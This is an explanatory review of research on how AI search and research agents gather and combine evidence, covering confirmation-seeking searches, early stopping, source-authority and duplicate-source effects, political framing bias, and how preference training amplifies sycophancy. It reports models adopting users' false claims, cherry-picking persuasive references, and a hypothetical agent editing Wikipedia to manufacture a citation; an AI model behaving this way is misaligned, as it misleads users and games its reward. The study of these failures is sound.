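The two GPT-5.6 models failed at retrieval. Sol retrieved a document supporting the right answer in 75.5% of runs when the user suggested no hypothesis, but in only 34.5% when the user suggested a wrong one. When it opened such a document, it never followed the user's suggestion, so its errors came from failing to find the evidence.

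When the user suggested a wrong hypothesis, 68% of Sol's queries contained the suggested name, compared with 15% without the hypothesis. For Luna, the share rose from 14% to 79%. Searching for a suggested name is a natural way to check it, but a keyword search returns documents containing that name, and in these worlds those documents supported the wrong answer. A search can therefore become one-sided even if the model isn't trying to please the user. A modern search engine that matches meaning as well as words might return more pages that contradict the hypothesis. Xiao and Yu can't separate a preference for confirming evidence from the mechanical effect of repeating the name.

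When the user suggested a wrong answer, Qwen3-Next usually retrieved documents that contradicted it but often didn't open them. When it had retrieved such a document, it opened one 39% of the time, compared with 77% when the user hadn't suggested the answer. MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku mostly opened the documents and went wrong afterwards. MiniMax gave the user's wrong answer in 45% of the runs in which it had read contradicting evidence, compared with 23% when no one had suggested that answer.

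When the user suggested the right name instead, accuracy rose by 2 to 30.5 points, with the largest gain for Luna, the model most harmed by wrong suggestions. Asking models to state their own hypothesis before searching had little consistent effect. Only GLM-5 changed clearly, improving by 9.5 points. But a model has no real beliefs about an invented world to start from, so its own guess may affect it less than a guess about a familiar subject would.

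### What the two instructions changed

Xiao and Yu tried two instructions on six models that had received the wrong hypothesis. The first was to search for evidence against the model's leading hypothesis before answering. The second was to open at least one source for each candidate answer the model had seen.

Asking for contrary evidence nearly restored Sol's accuracy and recovered about two-thirds of what Luna had lost. Asking the models to read both sides helped them about half as much. One likely reason is that the second instruction applies only to answers the model has already seen, so a model whose search never turns up the right name can follow it by reading one document.

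The results for the other models are harder to explain. GLM-5 became 30 points more accurate when told to look for contrary evidence, although it opened contradicting documents hardly more often. The instruction must have changed how it weighed documents it was already reading. Given the same instruction, MiniMax opened contradicting documents 7 points more often but became 10.5 points less accurate. Perhaps telling a model to doubt the leading answer also makes it abandon that answer when it is correct, but the experiment didn't test this.

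Sonnet 4.6, which the wrong hypothesis had not misled, hardly changed under either instruction. Xiao and Yu describe these tests as exploratory, but the results do show that counting the opposing sources a model opens is not enough to tell whether an instruction has helped.

### Persisting with a dead end

An agent's own earlier searches can also keep it on the same route. In another experiment, Xiao and Yu asked a model which organisation the curator of the fictional Norwick Trials had founded. The useful route ran through the curator's delegation and biography, while another route, through the organising committee, did not lead to the answer. Before the model began, the researchers gave it a record of ten searches along the useless route. For comparison, they gave it an equally long record of searches irrelevant to both routes.

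Eight of the nine models they tested were less likely to switch to the useful route after the dead end than after the irrelevant searches. The difference was modest for seven of them, between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points. The eighth, Qwen3-Next, switched in 87% of runs after the irrelevant searches and in 23.5% after the dead end. Describing the earlier work as the model's own or as a previous assistant's made no detectable difference, so the content of the record was enough to reduce switching. People, by contrast, persist with failing projects partly because they feel responsible for them.

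All three of Xiao and Yu's experiments are very different from ordinary browsing. The documents were tiny and had no cues, such as a publisher's reputation, to help the models judge them. The search tool matched only keywords, and the models could make only three to twelve calls, whereas a deep research agent may run dozens of searches. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released newer models since the tests. The differences between models are probably more informative than the exact figures, since the same wrong hypothesis lowered one model's score by 42 points and didn't lower another's at all.

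### Stopping too early

An agent that begins with unrepresentative evidence can recover if it keeps looking. The benchmark *DRNoise* (2026) tests whether agents keep looking. It has 100 questions, such as which supplier held a current safety certificate and also delivered all its March shipments on time. No single true document states the answer, so an agent has to piece it together, in this case from certificates and delivery records. A second version of each task adds one ordinary-looking page that states a wrong answer outright.

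That one page reduced the accuracy of four otherwise strong models by 66 to 88 points. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 82% to 16%. It ran 4.5 searches on average, down from 7.1, and retrieved a complete set of records for only 16% of the questions, down from 45%. When the researchers gave it all the records at once, along with the false page, it answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly. GPT-5.4 could evidently weigh the false claim against the records, but it usually stopped searching before it had them all.

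Early stopping doesn't explain every failure. In 10 of the 68 cases where the false page turned a right answer into a wrong one, GPT-5.4 had already retrieved a complete set of records. A general instruction to verify evidence raised its score from 12 to 28 in a single set of runs. An instruction that distinguished summaries from the underlying records raised it to 67, but the researchers wrote that instruction specifically for this kind of trap. The task is also unusually hard because only the false answer is stated directly. When the researchers replaced some of the records with a page that stated the true answer, the score rose from 12 to 63. On the open web, the truth about homework and reading scores may be in the tables of several studies, while a parenting site gives a one-line answer. For many other questions, though, some page states the right answer just as plainly.

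Agents that shop online stop early too. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol to find the best product for a user among 2,112 items on 88 pages of results. At high reasoning effort, Sol succeeded in 90% of runs when the shop ranked products neutrally. When the shop used common sales techniques, including sponsored listings and a ranking that buried the best product, Sol failed in all 50 runs, stopping on the first page each time. In a smaller shop, however, more reasoning raised its success rate from 51.7% to 90%.

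Another test from the same study suggests that a product's position affects how agents judge it as well as whether they look at it. The researchers moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top. Before the move, agents looked at it in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. Afterwards, they looked at it in all 60 and bought it in 48. Finding the best product is a different task from gathering a fair range of evidence, but an agent that settles for the first acceptable results will do badly at both.

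Training may encourage the habit. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a result from another benchmark, SeekBench, in which search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a similar pattern in deep research agents, which often follow one of several plausible directions before comparing them and then keep searching along the same path. Qwen3.5-122B's score on one benchmark rose from 46.7 to 60 when the researchers had it explore several hypotheses separately before choosing one. Other designs, such as Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues' *DeepRewind* (2026), let an agent take back a conclusion when later evidence undermines it.

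Longer searches don't guarantee better answers. In one of Shah and Ozgur's runs, GPT-5 made 162 calls and still put a series of regulatory events in the wrong order. On average, though, reading more makes the evidence less lopsided. In the ten-round test by Xiao and colleagues, which deliberately put one side's documents first, the Opened Mean was off by 0.84 after one round, 0.50 after four and 0.41 after ten. Most of the improvement came by the fourth round, and after ten the documents the agents had read were still a poor match for the pool.

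## How conflicting sources become one answer

Suppose a model has read six pages about homework. Two describe trials that found no benefit for young children, one describes a small gain in reading, and three are columns by parents. To combine these into one answer, the model has to choose which facts to include, how far to trust each page, and how much space to give a minority view. It also has to choose the wording, since the same six pages could be summarized as "research shows little benefit" or "studies disagree".

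The right way to combine sources depends on why they disagree. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorted 458 questions by the kind of disagreement in their search results. Some pages only seem to conflict, and one person could accept all of them. For example, buses may be better than cars in one city and worse in another. A good answer combines such pages without presenting them as opposing sides. If opinions or research findings really clash, the answer should describe each side neutrally. If some pages are out of date, it should follow the newer ones, and if a page is wrong, it should ignore it. Models usually gave accurate answers but often handled the disagreement wrongly. Only five of the questions involved misinformation, but the researchers did not choose the questions at random.

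A model can err by hiding a disagreement or by exaggerating one. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026) gives the example of a battle for which one source counts 15,000 casualties and another 1,500. Neither source supports an average of the two, so a good summary reports the discrepancy. The opposite error is false balance, which *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one.

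### True statements, slanted answer

Informational bias, the slant that comes from choosing which true facts to include, can start in the articles a model reads. One article about a school board that bans homework might mention that the board's chair once ran a tutoring company, and another that test scores fell the year before. Both facts could be true, but they would push readers in different directions.

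*Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (Lai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) introduces PoliFrameQA, a test of how much of this bias remains when a model combines several articles. Each of its 1,907 questions about American politics comes with three articles on the same event, from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. The researchers kept only questions that each article could answer on its own, so that no side lacked the relevant information.

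GPT-4o-mini first answered every question from each article separately, and another model split these answers into about 71,400 individual facts. Roughly 47,000 were shared by more than one side. Of the facts from only one side, 19,200 were neutral and 5,200 were biased, meaning that including them could sway a reader. The models under test then received all three articles and wrote one answer.

Let $U$ be the neutral facts, with repeats removed, and let $B_L$, $B_C$ and $B_R$ be the biased facts from the left, centre and right. If $A$ is the set of facts in the model's answer, and $|X \cap A|$ counts the facts in $X$ that the answer expresses, the three measures are

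$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|U \cap A|}{|U|} \qquad \text{BiasRatio} = \frac{|(B_L \cup B_C \cup B_R) \cap A|}{|A|} \qquad \text{SBias}^k = \frac{|B_k \cap A|}{|B_k|}$$

where $k$ stands for one of the three sides, and SBias is short for selective bias. Suppose three articles on the homework ban contain 12 neutral facts, four biased facts from the left, two from the centre and four from the right. A model writes an answer with ten facts: six neutral ones, one biased fact from the left and three from the right. Coverage is 6/12, or 50%. BiasRatio is 4/10, or 40%. Selective bias is 25% for the left, 0% for the centre and 75% for the right, so the answer has favoured the right's framing.

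The table shows the results for the full set of questions, in percent. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the reference answers, so its scores aren't comparable with the others.

| Model | Coverage | BiasRatio | SBias, left | SBias, centre | SBias, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.7 | 11.3 | 62.0 | 65.6 | 67.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 56.5 | 10.2 | 60.2 | 60.3 | 61.2 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 54.6 | 10.9 | 56.5 | 52.4 | 54.2 |
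| TxGemma-9B | 54.2 | 10.8 | 48.7 | 48.5 | 51.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 47.6 | 7.6 | 55.2 | 56.5 | 59.6 |

Every model repeated at least about half of the biased facts, so the answers clearly inherited bias from the articles. It is less clear whether they amplified it. Biased facts made up 8 to 11% of the facts in the answers, compared with about 7% of the reference facts, or perhaps 12% after merging repeats. The models also repeated biased facts about as often as neutral ones, but that comparison is rough because many neutral facts appeared in several articles and so were more likely to get into the answer.

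The evidence that models favour one side is weak. The four models other than GPT-4o-mini all repeated more of the right's biased facts than of the centre's, by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points. Lai and colleagues describe this as selective amplification, but the 95% confidence interval for each model's gap includes zero (for Llama-2-7B, it runs from −1.3 to +7.5 points). When the researchers generated new answers to 100 of the questions with different random seeds, the gap changed sign for two of the three models they tried.

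People also disagree about which facts are biased. Five annotators judged each of 594 one-sided facts, and their agreement was 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With other methods of correcting for chance, it was between 0.24 and 0.30. The automatic labels matched the annotators' majority view about as well as the annotators matched each other, which is good enough for comparing models. However, the absolute levels of bias depend on where the researchers set the threshold.

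### Newer models and attempts to remove the slant

Newer and larger models were not consistently less biased. On a subset of 500 questions, BiasRatio stayed between 7.9% and 12.0% for eight Qwen and Llama models released from 2023 to 2025. Making the model about ten times larger barely changed BiasRatio for Llama 3.1 and lowered it from 11.5% to 9.0% for Qwen2.5, but in both families the larger model repeated more of the biased facts from every side, by 3 to 13 points.

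Which Llama generation appears more biased depends on the measure. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher BiasRatio than Llama-2-7B (11.8% against 7.9%), but it repeated a smaller share of each side's biased facts. Its answers were about half as long, so the biased facts it did repeat made up a larger share of the text. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for the leading commercial models.

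Lai and colleagues then tried four ways to reduce the bias. One prompt defined left, centre and right reporting and asked for balanced coverage, and another asked the model to be neutral. The other two used preference training, in which the model learned from pairs of answers with more and less bias. The table shows the results on the 500 questions, in percent. The researchers tried reinforcement learning only on Llama because of its cost.

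| Method | Llama-2-7B coverage | Llama-2-7B BiasRatio | Qwen2-7B coverage | Qwen2-7B BiasRatio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 7.9 | 54.0 | 10.0 |
| Definitions and request for balance | 43.7 | 7.0 | 44.8 | 7.1 |
| Request for neutrality | 43.7 | 6.7 | 42.8 | 6.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 40.4 | 6.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Direct preference optimisation | 22.8 | 2.6 | 20.6 | 2.4 |

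Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on the pairs without a separate reward model, produced by far the lowest BiasRatio. It also cut coverage by 21.9 points for Llama and 33.4 for Qwen. Lai and colleagues conclude that the methods worked mainly by making models leave facts out. For example, a report on the homework ban could avoid slant by including only the fact that the board voted on Tuesday, but it would be nearly useless to readers.

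This explanation doesn't fit the finding that both models repeated a slightly larger share of each side's biased facts after direct preference optimisation than before. An answer that keeps its biased facts and drops neutral ones should have a higher BiasRatio, but the ratio fell, and the paper doesn't explain why. The loss of coverage is therefore a more dependable result than the apparent drop in bias.

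### What makes a page convincing

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, ran an early test of how models answer when web pages conflict, using questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave models one real web passage for "yes" and one for "no", and recorded which passage the answer followed. For every model except GPT-4, the answer followed a passage much more often if it closely matched the question. Adding scientific references or a more objective tone made little difference or made a passage less convincing, but adding a single line at the top saying that the text was about the question made it substantially more convincing.

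Relevance still seems to matter in current products, at least for which pages they cite. *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026), a study of two million citations, found that the match between a page and users' prompts was the strongest predictor of how often models cited the page. An increase of one standard deviation in this match was associated with about 30% more citations.

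Favoring relevant sources is sensible, but it gives slanted questions another way to influence answers. A blog post called "Why homework harms children" matches the question "Why does homework harm children?" better than a careful review of the evidence does. A model that relies on this match may adopt the post's conclusion even when it has read both.

Wan and colleagues removed web addresses and dates, so their models saw only the text. When models can see the source, it affects which claims they accept. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or event, and attributed each table to an invented source. The models generally preferred information from government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and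 accounts with more followers.

*Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that open models adopted the same wrong answer least often when a note hedged it and most often when the note attributed it to a verified source. A writer's own confidence may have less influence than such an attribution. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026), changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" had almost no effect on a Qwen model.

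Deferring to authority is often reasonable, since a statistics office usually knows more about school hours than an anonymous account does. But a source's name can outweigh what it offers. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models choose products, hotels and papers to cite. The models picked the item from a favoured source about two-thirds of the time even when it met one requirement fewer than the item from a disfavoured source. Hiding the sources weakened this preference. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that such preferences are strongest in large models and similar across models. If so, asking a second chatbot won't do much to correct the first one's bias.

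### Do copies count as confirmation?

If ten newspapers print the same agency story about homework, a reader has only one report. The rule for updating on a source's word gives the same result. In the earlier example, a user's assertion raised the probability of a claim from 10% to 18%. Three independent reports of that quality would raise it to 47%. But if two of the three are automatic reprints of the first, the probability should stay at 18%, because they would have appeared whether or not the claim was true.

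In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested whether models follow this rule. They gave four models false claims about invented people, so that the reports were almost the only evidence. The table shows the percentage of 80 claims that each model accepted as true.

| Evidence supplied | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
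| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three identical reports, three outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Three identical reports, one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Three identical reports, with a note that they are one source | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |
| Three differently worded reports | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Three differently worded reports, with a note that they are rewrites | 57 | 99 | 97 | 36 |

The two small models treated copies from different outlets as strong confirmation and ignored the note that the copies had one source. But ten copies persuaded them less than three did, so they weren't simply counting. Gemini Flash accepted almost any claim after one report, so copies could add little to its confidence. Gemini Pro came closest to the rule. Identical copies had no statistically clear effect on it, and it rejected every claim when told that the copies had one source. But it accepted the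 claim every time after three differently worded reports, and a note saying they were rewrites only partly reversed this.

On the real web, copies are common and rarely come with such a note. Metales and colleagues found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles published between 2017 and 2019 had a near-copy from another outlet. They regard this as a minimum because their sample left out many of the matching articles. Their text-matching program detected 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the versions that three language models had rewritten.

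Repetition can override a model's preference for authoritative sources. In the experiments by Schuster and colleagues, all 13 models switched from the government's version to a social media version when two accounts each posted the same table. Showing one account's table twice had nearly the same effect (30 points on average, compared with 34 for two accounts), but showing the table once with both accounts listed above it had an effect of only 6 points. The models were evidently influenced more by the repeated text than by the number of people behind it. Telling them not to let repetition influence their choice reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences.

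Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, compared the effects of paraphrases and distinct documents on models' answers, using web documents on 1,635 controversial questions. Each model received documents that contradicted its initial answer. Paraphrases of a single document changed the answer in 70 to 77% of cases, compared with 63 to 68% for distinct documents. When the answer did change, it took about two paraphrases on average, but fewer distinct documents. Models were also poor at identifying which document had influenced them most. Llama-3.1-70B named the correct one for only 26% of questions.

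How a system divides its sources also affects how much weight each one gets. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small open models the same 160 words of evidence, either as one record or as four. Splitting text from a single source into four records raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging text from four separate sources into one record lowered that probability by 9 to 32 points. A search tool that cuts a long homework report into several passages may therefore give the report more influence without adding evidence.

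Having several agents check each other doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read the same feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, whether they decided by majority vote or left the decision to a judge model that could see the original material.

These findings give some support to WebGPT's warning about entrenching existing beliefs, since a popular view will usually appear on many pages that borrow from each other. But how often a view is published can differ from how many people believe it, so a campaign group that places one article on 50 sites could gain the same advantage for a fringe view. Agreement between sources still matters when they are independent, because several independent trials with the same result are much better evidence than one. None of these experiments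 tested a commercial product with live search, where the search engine may remove some duplicates before the model sees them.

### Stereotypes in the documents

Retrieved pages can also lead a model to express prejudices it has mostly learned to avoid. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) tested this with questions that often don't give enough information to answer them. In one, a man and a woman arrive late for a board meeting, and the model has to say which was the secretary. The right answer is "unknown". The paper measured bias as the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage that reverse the stereotype.

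The researchers gave 16 models ten retrieved sentences with each question. On questions about gender, sentences expressing stereotypes increased every model's bias. GPT-3.5's bias score rose from 5.2 to 14.5 points, and that of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini rose from 2.1 to 9.7. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-72B had almost no bias without the sentences (−0.5) but reached 12.2 with them. Sentences that reversed the stereotypes generally shifted bias in the opposite direction. The retrieved sentences had much less influence when the question itself included enough information to determine the answer.

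Zhang and colleagues call this amplification, and the answers were indeed more biased than the models were on their own. But they were less biased than the documents, since every retrieved sentence was stereotyped and the answers leaned toward the stereotype by at most 40 points. The documents were single sentences from research datasets on prejudice, where stereotypes are far more concentrated than in ordinary search results. When only about half of the collection was stereotyped, bias rose for some models and fell for others.

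This may explain why Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, found that retrieval reduced social bias overall, across several document collections and more than 13 types of bias. Step-by-step reasoning increased bias in their tests, even as it made answers more accurate. Whether browsing makes a model more prejudiced seems to depend largely on what it retrieves. In the experiment by Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, for example, searching the live web with Google made Gemini more likely to choose stereotyped nationalities.

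## What training rewards

Training can also add a bias that is absent from the user's question, the model's training text and the pages it finds. Suppose a model writes two answers to "Why is homework bad for young children?" from the same balanced set of pages. One gives five reasons with five citations, and the other starts by explaining that the evidence is mixed. If judges regularly prefer the first, a model trained on their choices will learn to write answers that agree with the user, and better sources won't fix this.

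### How WebGPT's judges compared answers

WebGPT's training data came from 56 contractors, most with a university degree, and the five busiest supplied about half of it. Comparing two answers took them about ten minutes. Under the full procedure, a contractor read the question and the first answer, rated how trustworthy its references were, and marked how well they supported each claim. The contractor then did the same for the second answer, compared the two on points such as coherence and unsupported information, and gave an overall verdict.

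Judges counted a claim as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge, and they did not have to do any research of their own. Nakano and colleagues had good reasons for this rule, since checking a claim against a passage is much easier than finding out whether it is true, and judges agree more often when they follow a clear procedure. Even so, two judges agreed only about 73% of the time.

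The researchers used only the overall verdict in training, and they merged "much better" with "better". The detailed ratings affected training only if they changed a judge's verdict, and for most of the project judges could skip them in 90% of comparisons. The researchers tried training the reward model to predict some of the detailed ratings, but this didn't make it noticeably more accurate.

A judge might see an answer about homework that quotes four sleep researchers, with genuine quotes that support every claim. The model may also have opened two good studies on reading and quoted neither, or it may never have looked for any. The judge can't tell, because only the answer and its references are shown. Judges were told to consider, in rough order of importance, unsupported information, whether the answer dealt with the core question, further helpful information, coherence and irrelevant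 material. None of these criteria covers whether the references represent the evidence as a whole.

Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure encouraged models to "cherry-pick" references that would persuade the judges, whether or not these represented the evidence fairly. They expected this to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions. They reported only "early signs" of it, namely that WebGPT accepted the assumptions in questions, and their own experiment on question stance gave little evidence that it did. They did not count how often WebGPT read contrary evidence and left it out, so selective citation remained plausible but unmeasured.

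The WebGPT paper also describes an extreme case, in which a model that could fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference. Training would probably reinforce this behavior if the model ever happened to try it. The paper describes the risk as very low for WebGPT because it could only search and follow links.

### How selection enlarges a small preference

WebGPT's best-of-*n* method, which keeps the highest-scoring of 64 answers, can turn a slight preference among judges into a much stronger tendency in the answers users see.

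In an invented example, half of a model's answers to a question accept the question's false premise. Accepting the premise adds 0.3 points to an answer's reward, and scores otherwise vary at random with a standard deviation of 1. This lead is small, since a judge would prefer the accepting answer only 57% of the time. The table shows how often the selected answer accepts the premise.

| Answers to choose from | Chance that the chosen one accepts the premise |
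|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 58% |
| 16 | 63% |
| 64 | 67% |

The chance rises because, with 64 answers, only the very top of the score range matters. Near the average score, answers that accept the premise are about as common as those that reject it. At a score of 2.5, roughly where the best of 64 will be, those that accept it are twice as common.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general rule. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of preference training.) Let $g$ be 1 if an answer accepts the premise and 0 if it doesn't, and let $U$ be the share of the model's possible answers that score no higher than this one. If $P_N$ is the chance that the best of $N$ answers accepts the premise, then

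$$P_N - P_1 = N \,\text{Cov}(g,\, U^{N-1})$$

The covariance is positive when answers that accept the premise tend to have higher values of $U^{N-1}$. With 64 answers, the exponent is 63, so the value is about 0.53 for an answer that beats 99% of the others, 0.04 for one that beats 95%, and practically zero for an average one.

The rule also applies when judges favour corrections. If they did so by 0.3 points, choosing the best of 64 answers would cut acceptance of false premises from a half to about a third. If judges favoured acceptance instead, a model that rarely accepts false premises would offer few such answers to choose from, so a rate of 5% would rise only to about 9%. But a reward model that scores corrections higher on average isn't always safe, because a few unusually persuasive answers that agree with the user may still get the highest scores.

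Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself toward answers with high rewards, has a similar effect. In experiments on benchmark questions, the same researchers found that the rewards favoured agreement for a fair share of prompts. The arithmetic also applies to anything else judges slightly prefer, including an answer that quotes only one side.

### Do judges prefer agreement?

The classic evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which analyzed 15,000 comparisons of answers that the AI company Anthropic had collected for training. GPT-4 labeled the answers for 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people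 also tended to prefer truthful answers.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. A well-written answer that agreed with the misconception scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but it scored lower 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The test was demanding because each agreeing answer was the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts. Crowd workers, who couldn't look anything up, also became less reliable on harder misconceptions. Browsing may help, since a model that has found good sources can explain a correction instead of just asserting it.

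Using this reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy that Sharma and colleagues measured, but reinforcement learning against it increased two of them. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human preferences and separated agreement with users who were right from agreement with users who were wrong, which Sharma and colleagues' analysis of the comparisons did not do. In Anthropic's data, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which collected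 judgments in five countries. It was often largest where the user was right.

The datasets differed most when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters. The gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where judges slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The preference for agreement therefore depends on who judges and what they are asked to do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these preferences, so they can't show how much sycophancy each dataset would produce.

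Preference training does not make sycophancy inevitable. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) tested 22 models on 1,302 exam questions, each accompanied by a confident false claim from a supposed expert. GPT-4 adopted the false answer 80% of the time, GPT-5 4%, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at most 11%. Developers have evidently learned to counter the tendency, at least when the pressure is this direct. Judges' preference for agreement may also explain only part of the problem, since the models that Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested revised their answers toward claims from other sources as well as from users.

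### Training for warmth

Companies also train models to be friendly, which can reduce accuracy even if nobody rewards a false statement. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbots' replies from real conversations in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

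Across tests of general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The difference was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. A parent who writes despairingly about an exhausted seven-year-old before asking about homework may therefore get a less accurate answer than one who types only the question.

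The researchers ruled out several other explanations. Most of the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so training had not simply damaged them. Three models trained on the same conversations in a cold, direct style performed about as well as before or better. However, the warm and cold replies may have differed in ways besides warmth. The warm style also deliberately included validating language, so some of the models may have learned to validate users' beliefs along with their feelings. None of the models could search, so it is unclear how far retrieved evidence would have offset the effect.

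Giving a model personal information about the user can have a similar effect without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 points on average across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The users were fictional and the questions were written to elicit agreement, so the figures don't measure how often this happens in products that store information about their users.

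### What people reward in search answers

People judging a browsing model's answer also see its citations. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on a public website in spring 2025. Users asked a question, saw answers from two anonymous models that could search the web, and voted for the answer they preferred.

Longer answers and answers with more citations tended to win. All else being equal, an answer with a one-unit lead in length on the study's standardised scale would win about 58% of the time, and one with a one-unit lead in citations about 55%. Length mattered less when people wanted a simple fact.

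A language model checked whether each cited page in about 800 conversations supported the claim beside it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones had a coefficient of 0.27, which is practically the same. Citations that contradicted their claims had no clear effect. People seem to have rewarded citations without checking what they pointed to.

Voters also slightly favoured answers that cited technical sites, community blogs and social media, and slightly disfavoured those that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues looked at some of the losing answers and suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question, or out of date for questions about recent events. Voters were probably right to prefer the other answers in those cases.

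These are correlations. An answer with many citations may win because the model did more research, and the irrelevant citations may have appeared in answers that were better for other reasons. Voters chose the answer that suited them and weren't asked to check facts, whereas WebGPT's judges were instructed to look for unsupported claims. Still, Miroyan and colleagues propose that others use their data to train reward models. A reward model that simply predicted the voters' choices would probably learn to score answers higher for irrelevant citations, and best-of-*n* selection would then favour answers padded with them.

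### How search agents are trained now

Companies publish few details of how they train their search products. When OpenAI introduced its deep research agent in 2025, it said it had trained the agent by reinforcement learning on browsing tasks, some with known correct answers and others with rubrics, which are lists of what a good answer should contain. A language model graded the results. Known answers, rubrics and general judgments of quality reward different behavior, and none of the three fully covers contested questions.

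Training on questions with known answers is the best protection against flattery. If the agent is rewarded for naming the right year or supplier, it usually loses the reward when it accepts a user's false premise. But this kind of training can't use questions like "Should primary schools give homework?", which have no agreed answer. The reward also doesn't depend on how the agent reached its answer, so an agent that stops at the first page gets the same reward as one that reads both sides, if both are right. This may help explain why, in SeekBench, agents trained by reinforcement learning usually answered before they had enough evidence. The habit could carry over to contested questions, where the first page is a much less reliable guide.

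A rubric can cover questions that have no single right answer. For a question about homework, it might award one point each for discussing sleep, stress, reading scores and family time. A report could earn all four points even if it cited a large trial on sleep but only a blog post on reading, unless the rubric also covered the quality of the evidence. Whoever writes the rubric decides which considerations count, and the agent may learn to leave out of every report whatever the rubric omits.

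Rubrics can also accidentally reward agreement with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small Llama model on rubrics for 20 values and, separately, on rubrics that rewarded the opposite of each value. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases after 1,000 steps of training on the first set and 36.9% after the same number on the second, compared with 37.9% under a neutral judge. The gap between the two sets had grown steadily from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3 points.

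Three points is a modest effect, and the researchers had picked these 20 values as likely to encourage sycophancy. With 20 randomly chosen values, sycophancy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can teach a model to agree too much, but not that the rubrics used for commercial products do so.

The training method they used, called GRPO, can give small preferences a lot of weight. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a judge scores each one, and training uses only how an answer's score $r_i$ compares with the rest of its group:

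$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the group's average score and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Suppose four reports on homework score 7, 7, 7 and 8, and the last one got its extra point for sounding more supportive. Its value of $A$ is about 1.7, and the others get about −0.6. Scores of 2, 2, 2 and 10 would give exactly the same values. When answers are otherwise equally good, a judge's faint preference for agreement can therefore influence training as strongly as a large difference in quality. If all four reports score the same, there is nothing to learn from them, even if one drew on much fairer evidence.

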